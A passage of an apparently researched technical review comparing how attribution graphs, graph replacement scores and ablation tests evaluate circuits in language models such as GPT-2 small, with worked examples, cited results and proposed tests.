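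Zero ablation needs no other prompt, so it suits the question the graph is usually taken to answer, which is where this output came from. A contrast prompt narrows the question, as in the Merkel and Biden example. Pairing the Dallas prompt with one about Oakland doesn't test the branch of the graph that makes the model name a capital. One could test that branch by changing the word "capital" and keeping "Dallas". A few contrast prompts, each changing one thing, would together cover more of the graph than any single one.

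Contrast ablation also has a practical problem, because the contrast prompt activates features that the graph doesn't list. On a prompt about Oakland, the "Texas" features would be off and the "California" features on. If the tester changes only the features in the Dallas graph, the "Texas" features go to zero, but the "California" features stay off. The intervention is then partly a zero ablation, even though the tester used contrast values.

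A transcoder feature's activation is never negative, so with the rest of the model held fixed, its direct effect on the logit difference can't change sign. In a real graph, node A's fall from +4 to −4 would therefore have to involve at least two features, one that switches off and another that switches on. A tester who switched off only the first would score {B, C, D} at 2, or 33%, instead of the −33% in the table.

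Frozen attention causes a similar mismatch. If the attention patterns stay as they were on the clean prompt, the heads still attend to the clean answer's position in the empty circuit, where every feature has its contrast value. In the indirect-object task, those patterns largely determine the answer, because the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention to the right name. The empty circuit may therefore still give the right name a higher logit than the other name, and its score then differs from the contrast prompt's. Normalised scores are only meaningful if the empty circuit and the circuit under test go through exactly the same procedure.

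Writing contrast prompts can be partly automated. *CircuitKIT* includes ten ways of corrupting a prompt. Some change the answer, for example by swapping the entity it depends on, and others, such as paraphrasing, preserve it. Only the first kind is suitable for finding circuits, because an edit that preserves the answer gives the attribution method nothing to distinguish. The library therefore warns the user if the two prompts are equivalent. It also discards pairs with different numbers of tokens, because their activations would not line up by position. This length restriction is awkward for attribution graphs, whose prompts are often written by hand for a single case study.

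Published tests on features and neurons have mostly used one baseline each, so their scores are not on a common scale. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used task means for neurons, as Marks and colleagues did for autoencoder features, while other tests described earlier used a corrupted prompt, zero or values below zero. A direct comparison seems to be missing, but it would be easy to make. One could run the same keep-only test on the features that Chen, He and Mesgarani selected, using zeros, task means and the corrupted prompt in turn.

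## Where do graph scores and ablation tests disagree, and why?

In one special case, the graph replacement score and the keep-only test give the same number. Suppose that every edge in a graph is positive, the features have no activation thresholds, and the target is a single logit. Run the keep-only test in the local replacement model on the graph's own prompt, and set all error nodes and pruned nodes to zero. Let r(v) be the fraction of node v's normal activation that survives. Tokens keep their full value, so r is 1 for them, and it is 0 for error nodes and pruned nodes. Since a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges,

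r(t) = A(t, s₁) r(s₁) + A(t, s₂) r(s₂) + …

where A(t, s) is the share of t's normal input that comes from s. A backward random walk from t ends at a token with exactly this probability, and at the output logit that probability is the graph replacement score. The chain of three features that scored 0.41 earlier would therefore keep 41% of its logit in such a test.

Real graphs break every one of these conditions, and each break pushes the two measures apart in its own way.

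### The five-node graph, scored as a graph

The small graph from earlier violates only the first condition. Its nodes contribute +4 (A), +1 (B), +3 (C), −3 (D) and +1 (the error node E) to a logit difference of 6. Suppose the four features take all their input from token embeddings and the five nodes are in different layers. The absolute contributions add up to 12, so if pruned nodes count as errors, {A, C, D} has a graph replacement score of 10/12 and {A, B} has 5/12. The table compares these scores with the zero-ablation results.

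| Circuit | Graph replacement score | Graph completeness score | Keep-only, E ablated | Removal, E kept (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 42% | 59% | 83% | 17% |
| {A, C, D} | 83% | 91% | 67% | 33% |

{A, C, D} ranks higher on both graph scores, and {A, B} ranks higher on both ablation tests. The rankings differ because C and D cancel each other's effect on the logit difference but together hold half of the graph's influence, which is computed from absolute values. With signed shares, {A, B} would score 5/6 and {A, C, D} would score 4/6, the same as in the keep-only test.

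Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values, but this doesn't help here. D loses all its influence, the total falls to 9, and {A, C} scores 78% against 56% for {A, B}. In a keep-only test, {A, C} gives a logit difference of 7, which is 117% of the full model's, because it leaves out the suppressor D and keeps the feature that D was suppressing.

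The graph score also depends on where the cancelling features are. If all five nodes share one layer and position, the rule in the Neuronpedia report merges the pruned C and D with E into a single error of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. This doubles the score of {A, B} to 5/6, while {A, C, D} stays at 10/12. The two circuits now tie at 83%, although every contribution to the output is unchanged.

### Do cancelling features belong in the explanation?

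The graph scores are defensible. C and D are both active on the prompt, and removing C alone lowers the logit difference from 6 to 3, while removing D alone raises it to 9. An account that omits them will mispredict both experiments. The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small are a real example, and Wang and colleagues included them in their circuit.

The case for the ablation tests is that a graph of one prompt is supposed to explain one output. C and D together have no net effect on this output, and in a graph small enough for a person to read, they take up space that could go to B. There can also be thousands of such components that largely cancel, as Oskin found in his model. Some of the cancellation may also come from the dictionary rather than the model, since a transcoder can represent one MLP output as the sum of two large features that point in nearly opposite directions.

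Whether a circuit can omit C and D should depend on whether they vary together. If D is always active when C is, and in proportion, the pair never affects any output and is safe to drop. If D is sometimes off when C is on, the pair is a mechanism whose effects happen to cancel on this prompt, and a circuit without it will fail on others. A researcher could check this by recording both contributions on a hundred similar prompts, then ablating C, D and both. Grouping nodes into supernodes would not reveal the answer, because Ameisen and colleagues generally want the nodes in a supernode to affect later nodes with the same sign, so C and D would end up in different supernodes.

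### Error nodes

Graph scores count error nodes as failure, but many ablation tests leave them in place, which makes the keep-only score higher than the graph score. The scrambled malware request described earlier is the extreme case.

There is a less obvious bias in the other direction. An error node has one edge to each target, and that edge is the net effect of everything the transcoder missed at that layer and position. Opposing effects within the error therefore cancel before the score takes absolute values, while opposing effects from separate features do not. Suppose an output receives +3 from one feature and +1 from an error node, for a graph replacement score of 75%. If a different transcoder represents the same +3 as two features, +6 and −3, the score rises to 90%, although the error and the features' total effect are unchanged. A keep-only test without errors gives 75% in both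 cases.

To see how much of a disagreement comes from errors, one can run the keep-only test on many prompts, with and without the error nodes, and plot the gap between the two results against the graph replacement score. If the score accurately measures how much the output relies on unexplained parts, the gap should be widest on the prompts with the lowest scores. A flat plot would mean that the errors that lower the score aren't the ones that matter to the output.

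### Activation thresholds

Influence divides each target's incoming edges by the sum of their absolute values, so it measures each source's share of the input but not how the target would respond to losing it. For example, suppose a feature receives +20 and −18 from kept nodes and +2 from a pruned node, giving it a normal activation of 4. The kept nodes account for 38 of the 40 units of absolute input, so the feature scores as 95% explained. But ablating the pruned node halves the feature's input to 2. If the feature has a JumpReLU threshold of 3, it switches off, and the nodes downstream lose its contribution.

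Thresholds therefore tend to make graph scores overestimate sufficiency. The loss in the example is sudden, and it can happen at many places in a deep graph.

A tester can isolate the effect of thresholds by running the keep-only test twice in the local replacement model, once with every feature's on-off state fixed as it was on the clean prompt and once with the states recomputed, and comparing the results. The graph is linear in the first run, so if errors are ablated and the target is the same, any remaining disagreement with the graph score must come from signs. Ge and colleagues' sum of signed attributions corresponds to the first run, so it corrects for signs but not for thresholds.

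### One prompt or many

A graph score describes one prompt, while a patching score is usually an average over a task. The two can disagree in either direction. Pruning the features that mark a prompt as arithmetic can lower the graph score a lot, but it barely changes a keep-only score with a contrast baseline, because the baseline supplies those features' values. Conversely, a graph can score well on its own prompt but fail a test over the whole task because its features are inactive on other prompts.

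To test for this cause, one could build a graph for each of, say, 50 prompts and run the keep-only test for each graph on all 50. High values on each graph's own prompt and low values on the others would mean that the graphs are accurate but too specific, which no score computed from a single graph can reveal.

### A whole distribution or one logit difference

An attribution graph often covers several likely next tokens, whereas patching studies usually measure the logit difference between two. A feature that raises the logits for "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change that difference, so including it in a circuit improves the graph score but not the ablation result.

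Graph scores and ablation tests can also disagree because of features that act on the wrong answer. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The features for Michael Jordan promote basketball features, which raise the "basketball" logit and lower the "football" logit. A graph with "basketball" as its only output misses the effect on "football". If the graph also includes "football", that branch has little weight because the model gives the token a low probability. The logit difference between the two sports counts both effects in full. A circuit can therefore recover more or less of the logit difference than its graph score suggests, depending on whether it keeps the features that suppress "football".

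To test this, one can build two graphs of the same prompt, one for the likely next tokens and one for the logit difference, and prune them to the same size. Both graphs are then scored by KL divergence and by logit difference. If the choice of target explains the disagreement, the first graph should score better on KL divergence and the second on logit difference. In Llama, small FAP and RelP circuits tied on divergence but not on faithfulness, which suggests that the measure matters.

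### Does influence predict ablation effects?

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well influence predicts ablation effects on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, one at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the model's output with and without the ablation. They used constrained patching, with attention held fixed, and repeated the experiment over different ranges of layers. They then correlated the divergence with the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output logit, and its influence, all of which can be read from the graph without ablation. Influence predicted the divergence best, followed by the direct edge and then activation.

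This is good evidence for preferring influence to the two simpler rankings. It shows that paths through other features matter, which influence includes and a direct edge misses. It is much weaker evidence about graph scores.

The correlation is a Pearson correlation between logarithms, averaged over the prompts. Taking logarithms turns any relationship of the form y = c·xᵏ into a straight line, so the correlation would be perfect even if influence overstated every effect a hundredfold, or if the effects grew with the square of influence. It measures order and relative size, whereas a graph score of 0.8 is meant to be an absolute amount. Ameisen and colleagues describe their default pruning as "only reducing the behavior explained by 20%", but the 20% is a drop in a graph score, and they did not measure how much of the output survives.

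The larger problem is that the experiment ablates features one at a time, while pruning selects a set. In the five-node graph, ablating A, B, C or D alone changes the logit difference by 4, 1, 3 and 3 units respectively, ignoring signs. These changes are proportional to the nodes' influence, so the correlation is exactly 1. Converting the logit difference into probabilities for two tokens and using KL divergence, as Ameisen and colleagues did, gives a correlation of about 0.83. Influence passes the test by either measure, yet the circuit it would choose, {A, C, D}, does worse than {A, B} in every ablation test. KL divergence is never negative, so, like influence, it counts a feature as important whether the feature supports the answer or opposes it.

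The other gap concerns the many features that Chen, He and Mesgarani found to matter together but to have no measurable effect alone. A log-log plot cannot show a feature whose effect is exactly zero. Also, if a ranking is used to select sets of features, agreeing with single-feature ablation does not obviously make it better.

In a second experiment on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another with the change in the second feature's activation when they ablated the first. The rank correlation was 0.72. In scatter plots for three example prompts, few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect. Part of this agreement comes from the method itself, because the patched range and the frozen attention nearly guarantee the direct effects on nearby features. Ameisen and colleagues also divided each change by the target's original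 activation and dropped its sign, to match influence, so the comparison doesn't distinguish a feature that excites another from one that inhibits it by the same amount.

A set-level version of the first experiment would need nothing new, since Ameisen and colleagues scored graphs on 260 prompts and varied the pruning threshold. A keep-only test at each threshold would measure how much of the behaviour survives, and the results could be compared with the graph scores at the same thresholds. The acronym graph, which they pruned at four thresholds, would be a good place to start.

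### Choosing between transcoders by graph score

Graph scores are only loosely linked to ablation results, but researchers still use them to decide which transcoder is better. Ameisen and colleagues say they use the scores to track progress and find prompts on which the method does badly, not as fundamental quantities to optimise. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, and check its correctness by explained variance (0.7 to 0.8), graph replacement score (about 0.8) and graph completeness score (about 0.95) on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They describe reconstruction error as a proxy for the graph replacement score, and also tried training on the score itself, but the results were unstable and noisy. Training on the score may be undesirable anyway, because a transcoder could raise it by splitting its output into large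 features that cancel, as in the example with +6 and −3.

A more recent case is the comparison of four ways to make a cross-layer transcoder sparse by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*. Their proposal keeps a fixed number of features per token and lets the features compete across all layers, so that layers that are hard to reconstruct get more of them. They trained all four kinds on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and scored attribution graphs on the same 100 prompts:

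| Architecture | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Graph replacement score | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that their method gives "more complete circuits". Graph completeness scores differ by 0.013 from the worst architecture to the best, and graph replacement scores by 0.040. The paper reports averages without a spread, so it is hard to tell how many of the 100 prompts favour the new method. Zhuo and colleagues do not ablate or otherwise intervene on the graphs' features, so their conclusion rests on these two scores. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by the evidence behind them, and place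 claims that need an intervention and a measured change in behaviour near the top. By that standard, "more complete" describes the graphs and is not yet a tested claim about the model.

The JumpReLU row is the most informative because this transcoder leaves the most variance unexplained, yet has the second-highest score on both measures. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features, which give influence more paths. That explanation is reasonable, but it also raises a concern about the measure, because extra features can add absolute weight without explaining the output any better. A keep-only test with a fixed number of features and no error nodes would check whether the score reflects a better explanation. If it does, the JumpReLU transcoder should recover more of the output than the one with TopK in each layer.

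### The greater-than task, studied both ways

GPT-2 small can continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a two-digit number above 37. Researchers have studied this behaviour using patching, transcoders and attribution graphs, so comparing their findings shows how much the method affects the result.

The original study used patching and found that the MLP in layer 10 (counting from 0) is important, and that particular neurons in it raise the logits of years after the start year and lower those of years before it. The study's metric was the probability difference, the total probability on later years minus the total on the other years, averaged over many prompts.

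In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) studied the task again, using a transcoder for each MLP. They traced a single prompt back from the output to features in layer 10, which got their input through head 1 in layer 9, in agreement with the original study. They then ran all 100 prompts with start years from 1700 to 1799 and ranked the layer 10 features by how much their activation varied. Each of the top three responds to a certain range of start years and promotes the years after it.

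To test these features, they replaced the layer 10 MLP with its transcoder, kept the k highest-ranked features and set the others to zero, for k from 1 to 100. They did the same with the MLP's own neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the model's probability difference, while matching that took many more neurons. But adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance. That feature promotes all the year tokens about equally, which Dunefsky and colleagues suggest might be why it does harm. This explanation seems incomplete, because a perfectly equal boost would raise every year's probability by the same factor, which can't reduce the probability difference if the model already favours later years. The harm probably comes from small differences in the boost between years, or from how the last MLP responds.

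A graph score could not show this drop, whatever its cause. If each pruned node counts as a separate error, keeping one more node moves its weight from the unexplained part to the explained part. The graph replacement score can therefore only rise or stay level, whereas an ablation test can show that a feature makes a circuit worse.

The test also ablates only one layer, so it can't show whether the features that feed layer 10 are sufficient too. Ranking by variance fits poorly with zero ablation, because a feature that is equally active on all 100 prompts has no variance and ranks last, even though setting it to zero removes whatever it contributes.

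*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied attribution graphs to the task. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, 79 of them active per token, on GPT-2 small. They built a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 features with the strongest attribution to each of the ten most likely next tokens. They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years to see which years each feature promotes.

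Some of the features look like the original neurons, but others don't:

- The strongest input to the "18" logit is a layer 8 feature that promotes years above 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. It would promote 62 after a war that began in 1790.
- One feature affects the output only when the start year is 11.
- A feature that ranks 14th of 137 is active for start years below 27 and promotes years in the same low range, while it suppresses later ones.
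- The feature that ranks 6th of 146 for the "20" logit promotes even numbers after odd start years. In ordinary text it is active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".

Goodfire calls the picture somewhat less clean than the original and suggests that choosing features from several prompts might remove distractors. That would probably help with the feature for start year 11, where the graph is accurate for one prompt but too specific for the task.

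But the last two features may not be distractors. They look irrelevant only if the question is how the model picks a later year, whereas the graph explains why the model gives these ten tokens the probabilities it does. On the 1711 prompt, a feature that promotes low years helps explain why "18" is likely and "80" isn't, and a feature that promotes even numbers helps explain "18" and "20". Neither raises the probability difference much, because that metric treats 18, 19 and 80 as equally correct. The low-year feature should even lower it, since it also promotes wrong years such as 05. This real model therefore shows the divergence between explaining a whole distribution and explaining one contrast.

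These explanations could be tested on GPT-2 small. Ablating the even-number feature on the 1711 prompt should lower the probability of "18" and "20" and leave the probability difference almost unchanged. Ablating the low-year feature should shift probability towards later years, making "18" less likely but raising the probability difference. Goodfire ran no ablations, and the other two analyses have no graph scores, so nobody has yet compared the two kinds of measure on the same features for this task.

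## Does passing the tests show that the right mechanism was found?

An attribution graph could pass those ablations on GPT-2 small and still be wrong about how the model picks a later year. A keep-only test compares outputs, and a large model contains many subgraphs that give the same output as the whole model. The risk is greatest when researchers choose a subgraph by searching for one that passes.

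### Selection by cancellation

Suppose 40 nodes feed the output directly. Of these, 23 contribute +1 each to the logit difference and 17 contribute −1 each, for a total of 6. A tester keeps any six of the positive nodes and sets the other 34 to zero. The ablated nodes are 17 positive and 17 negative, so their contributions cancel and the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. All 100,947 ways to choose the six pass this test. They also pass subset completeness, because the omitted contributions sum to zero whichever part of the circuit the tester removes.

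Oskin found thousands of components in real models that largely cancel one another, so a circuit's omissions can offset one another in many ways. Whether a circuit benefits from this depends on how the researcher found it. A method that learns which nodes to keep by lowering the ablated model's error will pick omissions that offset one another whenever this lowers the error.

The 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers prunes its models with a learned mask of this kind. A later replication reproduced much of the original result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same error, and the circuits looked interpretable. The replication then compared the circuits with the models they came from.

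In the ordinary task, the model continues a clause such as "when Rita fell asleep," with "she" or "he". The replication also tried a nonsense version, in which the targets were "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right. The ordinary task needed about ten nodes, so the real behaviour was only somewhat easier to find than the nonsense one.

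The circuit for the ordinary task also works differently from the full model. In the full model, a head in layer 1 attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit includes that head but none of the nodes that control its attention, so the head attends equally to every position. The circuit still works because the nodes the head reads from are strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. In other circuits, pruning changes what some nodes represent. One node is active on male names in the full model but on female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned model.

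A third task asked for the pronoun that matches the first of two names, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged". The pruning data contained only prompts whose two names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The larger model tested gave the right pronoun 89% probability on such prompts and 81% when the genders matched, so it must mostly read the first name. In the replication, 77 of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds reached a low error. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so they had passed the test with a rule that the model doesn't follow.

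The final normalisation caused part of the trouble. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and this step then scales up whatever is left, so a circuit with a few weak contributions to the right answer can still produce it confidently. Holding the normalisation denominators at their original values made the circuits much larger at the same error. This change improved the results on matching genders in the larger model but worsened them in a smaller one.

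Earlier studies found that masks can give good results on vision tasks even in networks with random weights. One reply to the replication compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that a random network contains subnetworks that can learn a task well on their own, and argued that a useful part found by searching is still useful. But lottery ticket subnetworks are trained after the search. In the mask experiments the weights never change, so the information about the task has to come from the choice of mask.

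The replication's author expected attribution graphs to be more faithful than these circuits, though nobody had checked. There is good reason to expect this, because influence depends on the graph's edges and not on what happens after ablation, so it can't favour omissions whose effects cancel. Effects may still cancel by chance, as those of C and D do in the five-node example. Later steps can also select for omissions that cancel. This can happen when someone learns masks over features, tries several displayed subgraphs and reports the one that scores best, or picks the patching range with the largest effect.

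### Ablating random or adversarial subsets

Another reply came from a researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into separate components. The researcher's group had seen the same problem when pruning graphs. The researcher proposed ablating random subsets of everything outside the circuit, or subsets chosen adversarially to do the most harm, instead of ablating all of it at once.

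If each of the 34 outside nodes in the 40-node example has a 50% chance of being ablated, the average logit difference is still 6, but it varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.9. An adversary who ablated only the 17 positive outside nodes would bring the logit difference down to −11. If the outside nodes contributed nothing, it would be 6 in every case.

An adversary with too much freedom can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual inputs. The researcher's group therefore makes it choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts. An attribution graph has only one prompt, so the adversarial version first requires a family of similar prompts. The random version only requires repeating the keep-only test with a different subset ablated each time, then reporting the spread along with the average.

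### When the score favours the worse of two circuits

A faithfulness score can rank two circuits in the wrong order even without selection by cancellation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using four tasks in trained language models (indirect objects, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms) and ten small models with built-in circuits. On each task they ran the discovery methods EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which learns a mask over edges) with 30 random seeds each. They then compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method.

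Each circuit got two scores. The faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the circuit's outputs and the model's on 100 validation prompts, with lower meaning more faithful. The second score was the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, right or wrong. (For greater-than, it was the share on which the circuit named a later year.) A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower second score has the better faithfulness score. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks, with the average gap in the second score in brackets.

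| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

If the two scores were unrelated, about half of the pairs would be misranked, ignoring ties. Under resampling, the faithfulness score ordered most pairs correctly, and the two members of each misranked pair differed by only one or two prompts in a hundred. Zero ablation did much worse, misranking close to half of the pairs for some methods.

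Geng and colleagues also made pairs of circuits without a discovery method, by swapping some components of a known circuit for others while keeping its size the same. On the greater-than task, the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, and the circuit that looked more faithful was worse by 25.5 points on average. Using logit difference or probability difference instead of KL divergence led to similar mistakes.

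The zero-ablation result depends on how the study defines "worse". The second score always comes from a run with resampled values, even when the faithfulness score uses zeros. A high misranking rate for zeros therefore partly reflects Miller and colleagues' finding that the two baselines disagree about circuits. Someone who trusted zero ablation could blame the resampling score for the misranking. That objection doesn't apply to the resampling column, where both scores use the same kind of replacement. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without sharing its mechanism.

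They attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. The kept components still compute, but some of their inputs are now replacement values, which may disrupt one circuit more than another. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the original values of some ablated connections, choosing the same connections in both circuits. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair and accepted a set only if it also corrected the ranking on new prompts. They found such a set for 96 pairs. In 60 of these, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough. How strongly this supports their explanation depends on how easily the same search could overturn a correct ranking.

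Zero is a normal value for transcoder features, so this problem affects them less than heads and MLPs, but a kept feature still gets part of its input from ablated ones. A difference of a few points between two groupings of the same graph in a keep-only test is poor evidence for choosing one over the other.

### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

If a circuit describes what the model does, it should go wrong where the model goes wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on several tasks, including indirect objects in GPT-2 small. On 884 of 100,000 prompts, the model gave the repeated name a higher logit than the right one. Under mean ablation, the circuits they tested agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on far fewer of the prompts it got wrong:

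| Share of the model's errors that the circuit repeats | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 15.2% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 11.8% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 41.7% | 51.4% | 44.0% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 11.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

The 26 heads do very well by the usual measure, with a normalised faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation. They mostly compute the right answer, including on prompts where the model doesn't. The average logit difference doesn't reveal this because the model's errors are rare.

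With resampling, every circuit repeated a larger share of the model's errors, but part of that gain is probably noise. The 26 heads made more mistakes everywhere with resampled values, agreeing with the model on only 91.2% of the prompts it got right. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking replacement values only from prompts that the model gets wrong. This improved the match on errors, but adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name did at least as well. Giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC's circuit search raised the match on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% and lowered the match on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

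Restoring parts of the model worked much better. Starting from the 26 heads, a greedy search added 63 attention outputs, each a particular head at a particular position, with a reward for repeating the model's errors and a penalty for losing correct answers. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the results were:

| | Errors repeated | Correct answers repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Original 26 heads | 14.2% | 99.3% |
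| Expanded circuit | 75.1% | 98.9% |
| Random expansions of the same structure | 17.3–41.3% | not compared here |
| Constant added for the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |

The expansion reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so total agreement with the model rose by only 31 prompts in 26,000. A score averaged over all prompts would barely change. The gain also persisted under resampling, where the share of the model's errors that were repeated rose from 40.9% to 60.9%, and the share of its correct answers from 91.4% to 97.7%.

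Some of the missing computation involves the object in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what they would have read if the word were "snack". This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. The circuit had left out an influence on the answer that is unrelated to who gave what to whom.

A researcher can test attribution graphs by building them for prompts that the model gets wrong and checking whether the model gives the same wrong answer when everything outside the pruned graph is ablated. The method traces influence on whichever tokens the model gives high probability, so it doesn't favour the correct one. The test takes little work apart from finding errors, which are rare on tasks that the model does well.

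### Many circuits that fit equally well

Even a perfect match on every input may not identify a unique circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and then ran every subnetwork with all other nodes and edges removed. 85 subnetworks gave the right answer on all inputs. Reading each neuron as a logic gate gave an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

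Some of the 85 circuits presumably contain others plus a few useless connections. But choosing the smallest doesn't settle which one is right, since Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, perhaps because it then has less spare capacity.

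Méloux and colleagues say that the problem in these toy networks may not carry over to language models, but that someone would have to show why it goes away. Oskin found different sufficient sets in a GPT-2-sized model, which suggests that it does carry over. However, the only criterion for the toy networks was a keep-only test on correct answers. Removal tests, or comparing the neurons' activations with those in the full network, would probably rule out many of the 85.

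The usual pragmatic defence is that an explanation doesn't need to be the only one if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. This defence is reasonable for someone who wants to predict outputs. It is weaker for someone who uses a circuit to decide how to edit a model, because two circuits that predict the same outputs on ordinary inputs can predict different effects from an edit.

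### Comparing a circuit with random ones

How good must a score be to mean something? Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, answer with statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: after removing the circuit, the rest of the model's score should carry no information about the full model's score.
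- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The induction circuit of a small model passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits of GPT-2 small failed every test. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and half of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed without harming faithfulness.

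Two easier tests compare the circuit with random circuits, built by adding random paths from input to output until they reach a chosen size. A circuit passes the keep-only test if it is more faithful than at least 90% of the random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The removal test checks whether deleting the circuit does more damage than deleting a random one. Strangely, when values from a contrast prompt replaced the removed parts, removing either of these two circuits did more damage than replacing the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that a removal score alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

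Such a comparison would take little compute on an attribution graph. A tester could draw 100 random connected subgraphs of the same size and run the keep-only test on each, which adds 100 runs. But random subgraphs are a weak control. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of the 75 circuits outperformed all 100 of its random counterparts, so the comparison couldn't separate good circuits from mediocre ones. Subgraphs drawn from the graph's other high-influence features would be a stricter control, as in Birardi and Paulo's experiments.

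The circuit under test was found by a search, but the random circuits it was compared with were not. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) corrects for this by repeating the whole selection procedure on data whose labels may have been swapped within each pair of prompts. This tests whether the search would have found something as good by chance. The nonsense task in the weight-sparse replication served a similar purpose. As *Causal Localization* notes, even a clear result doesn't show that the chosen components are minimal or unique. For an attribution graph, an automatic pruning step is easy to repeat 100 times, but hand-picking 100 displayed subgraphs as a control is impractical.

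### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check which parts of the model matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, also tests what the parts are supposed to represent. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph in which each node computes a stated property of the input, and matches its nodes to parts of the model. The test then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true:

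1. Start at the output and work backwards.
2. If the hypothesis says that a part represents some property, replace its activation with one from a random other input that has the same value of that property.
3. If the hypothesis says that a part doesn't matter, take its activation from any random input.
4. Repeat for everything that feeds the parts in step 2, and measure how much of the model's performance survives.

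On the Dallas graph, the "Texas" supernode could take its value from a prompt about Houston, and the parts outside the graph could take theirs from a prompt about any city. If the graph is right, the answer should still be "Austin".

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Two partial versions of the hypothesis preserved 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and the full version preserved 72%. For the induction heads of a two-layer model, the standard explanation preserved only 35%. This low score helped the researchers improve the explanation. They revised it to include heads comparing three consecutive tokens and a few more paths, which raised the score to 86%.

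Causal scrubbing also deals with some of the cancellation problem, because it takes all the unimportant inputs to a node from the same random prompt. If C and D in the five-node graph always cancel, they will still cancel after the replacement, and omitting them does no harm. If they cancel only on the original prompt, the logit difference will change.

False hypotheses can still pass. Redwood gives the example of a hypothesis that omits the parts that work against a rule, such as the negative name mover heads, and so overstates how much the rule explains. The method also can't tell two properties apart if they always occur together in the data. One of its authors later called the metric the most reasonable one available, but wrote that it mainly produced negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. He suspects that few others adopted it partly because it makes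 explanations look bad, which he thinks they are. Others have since used it with some success on toy models.

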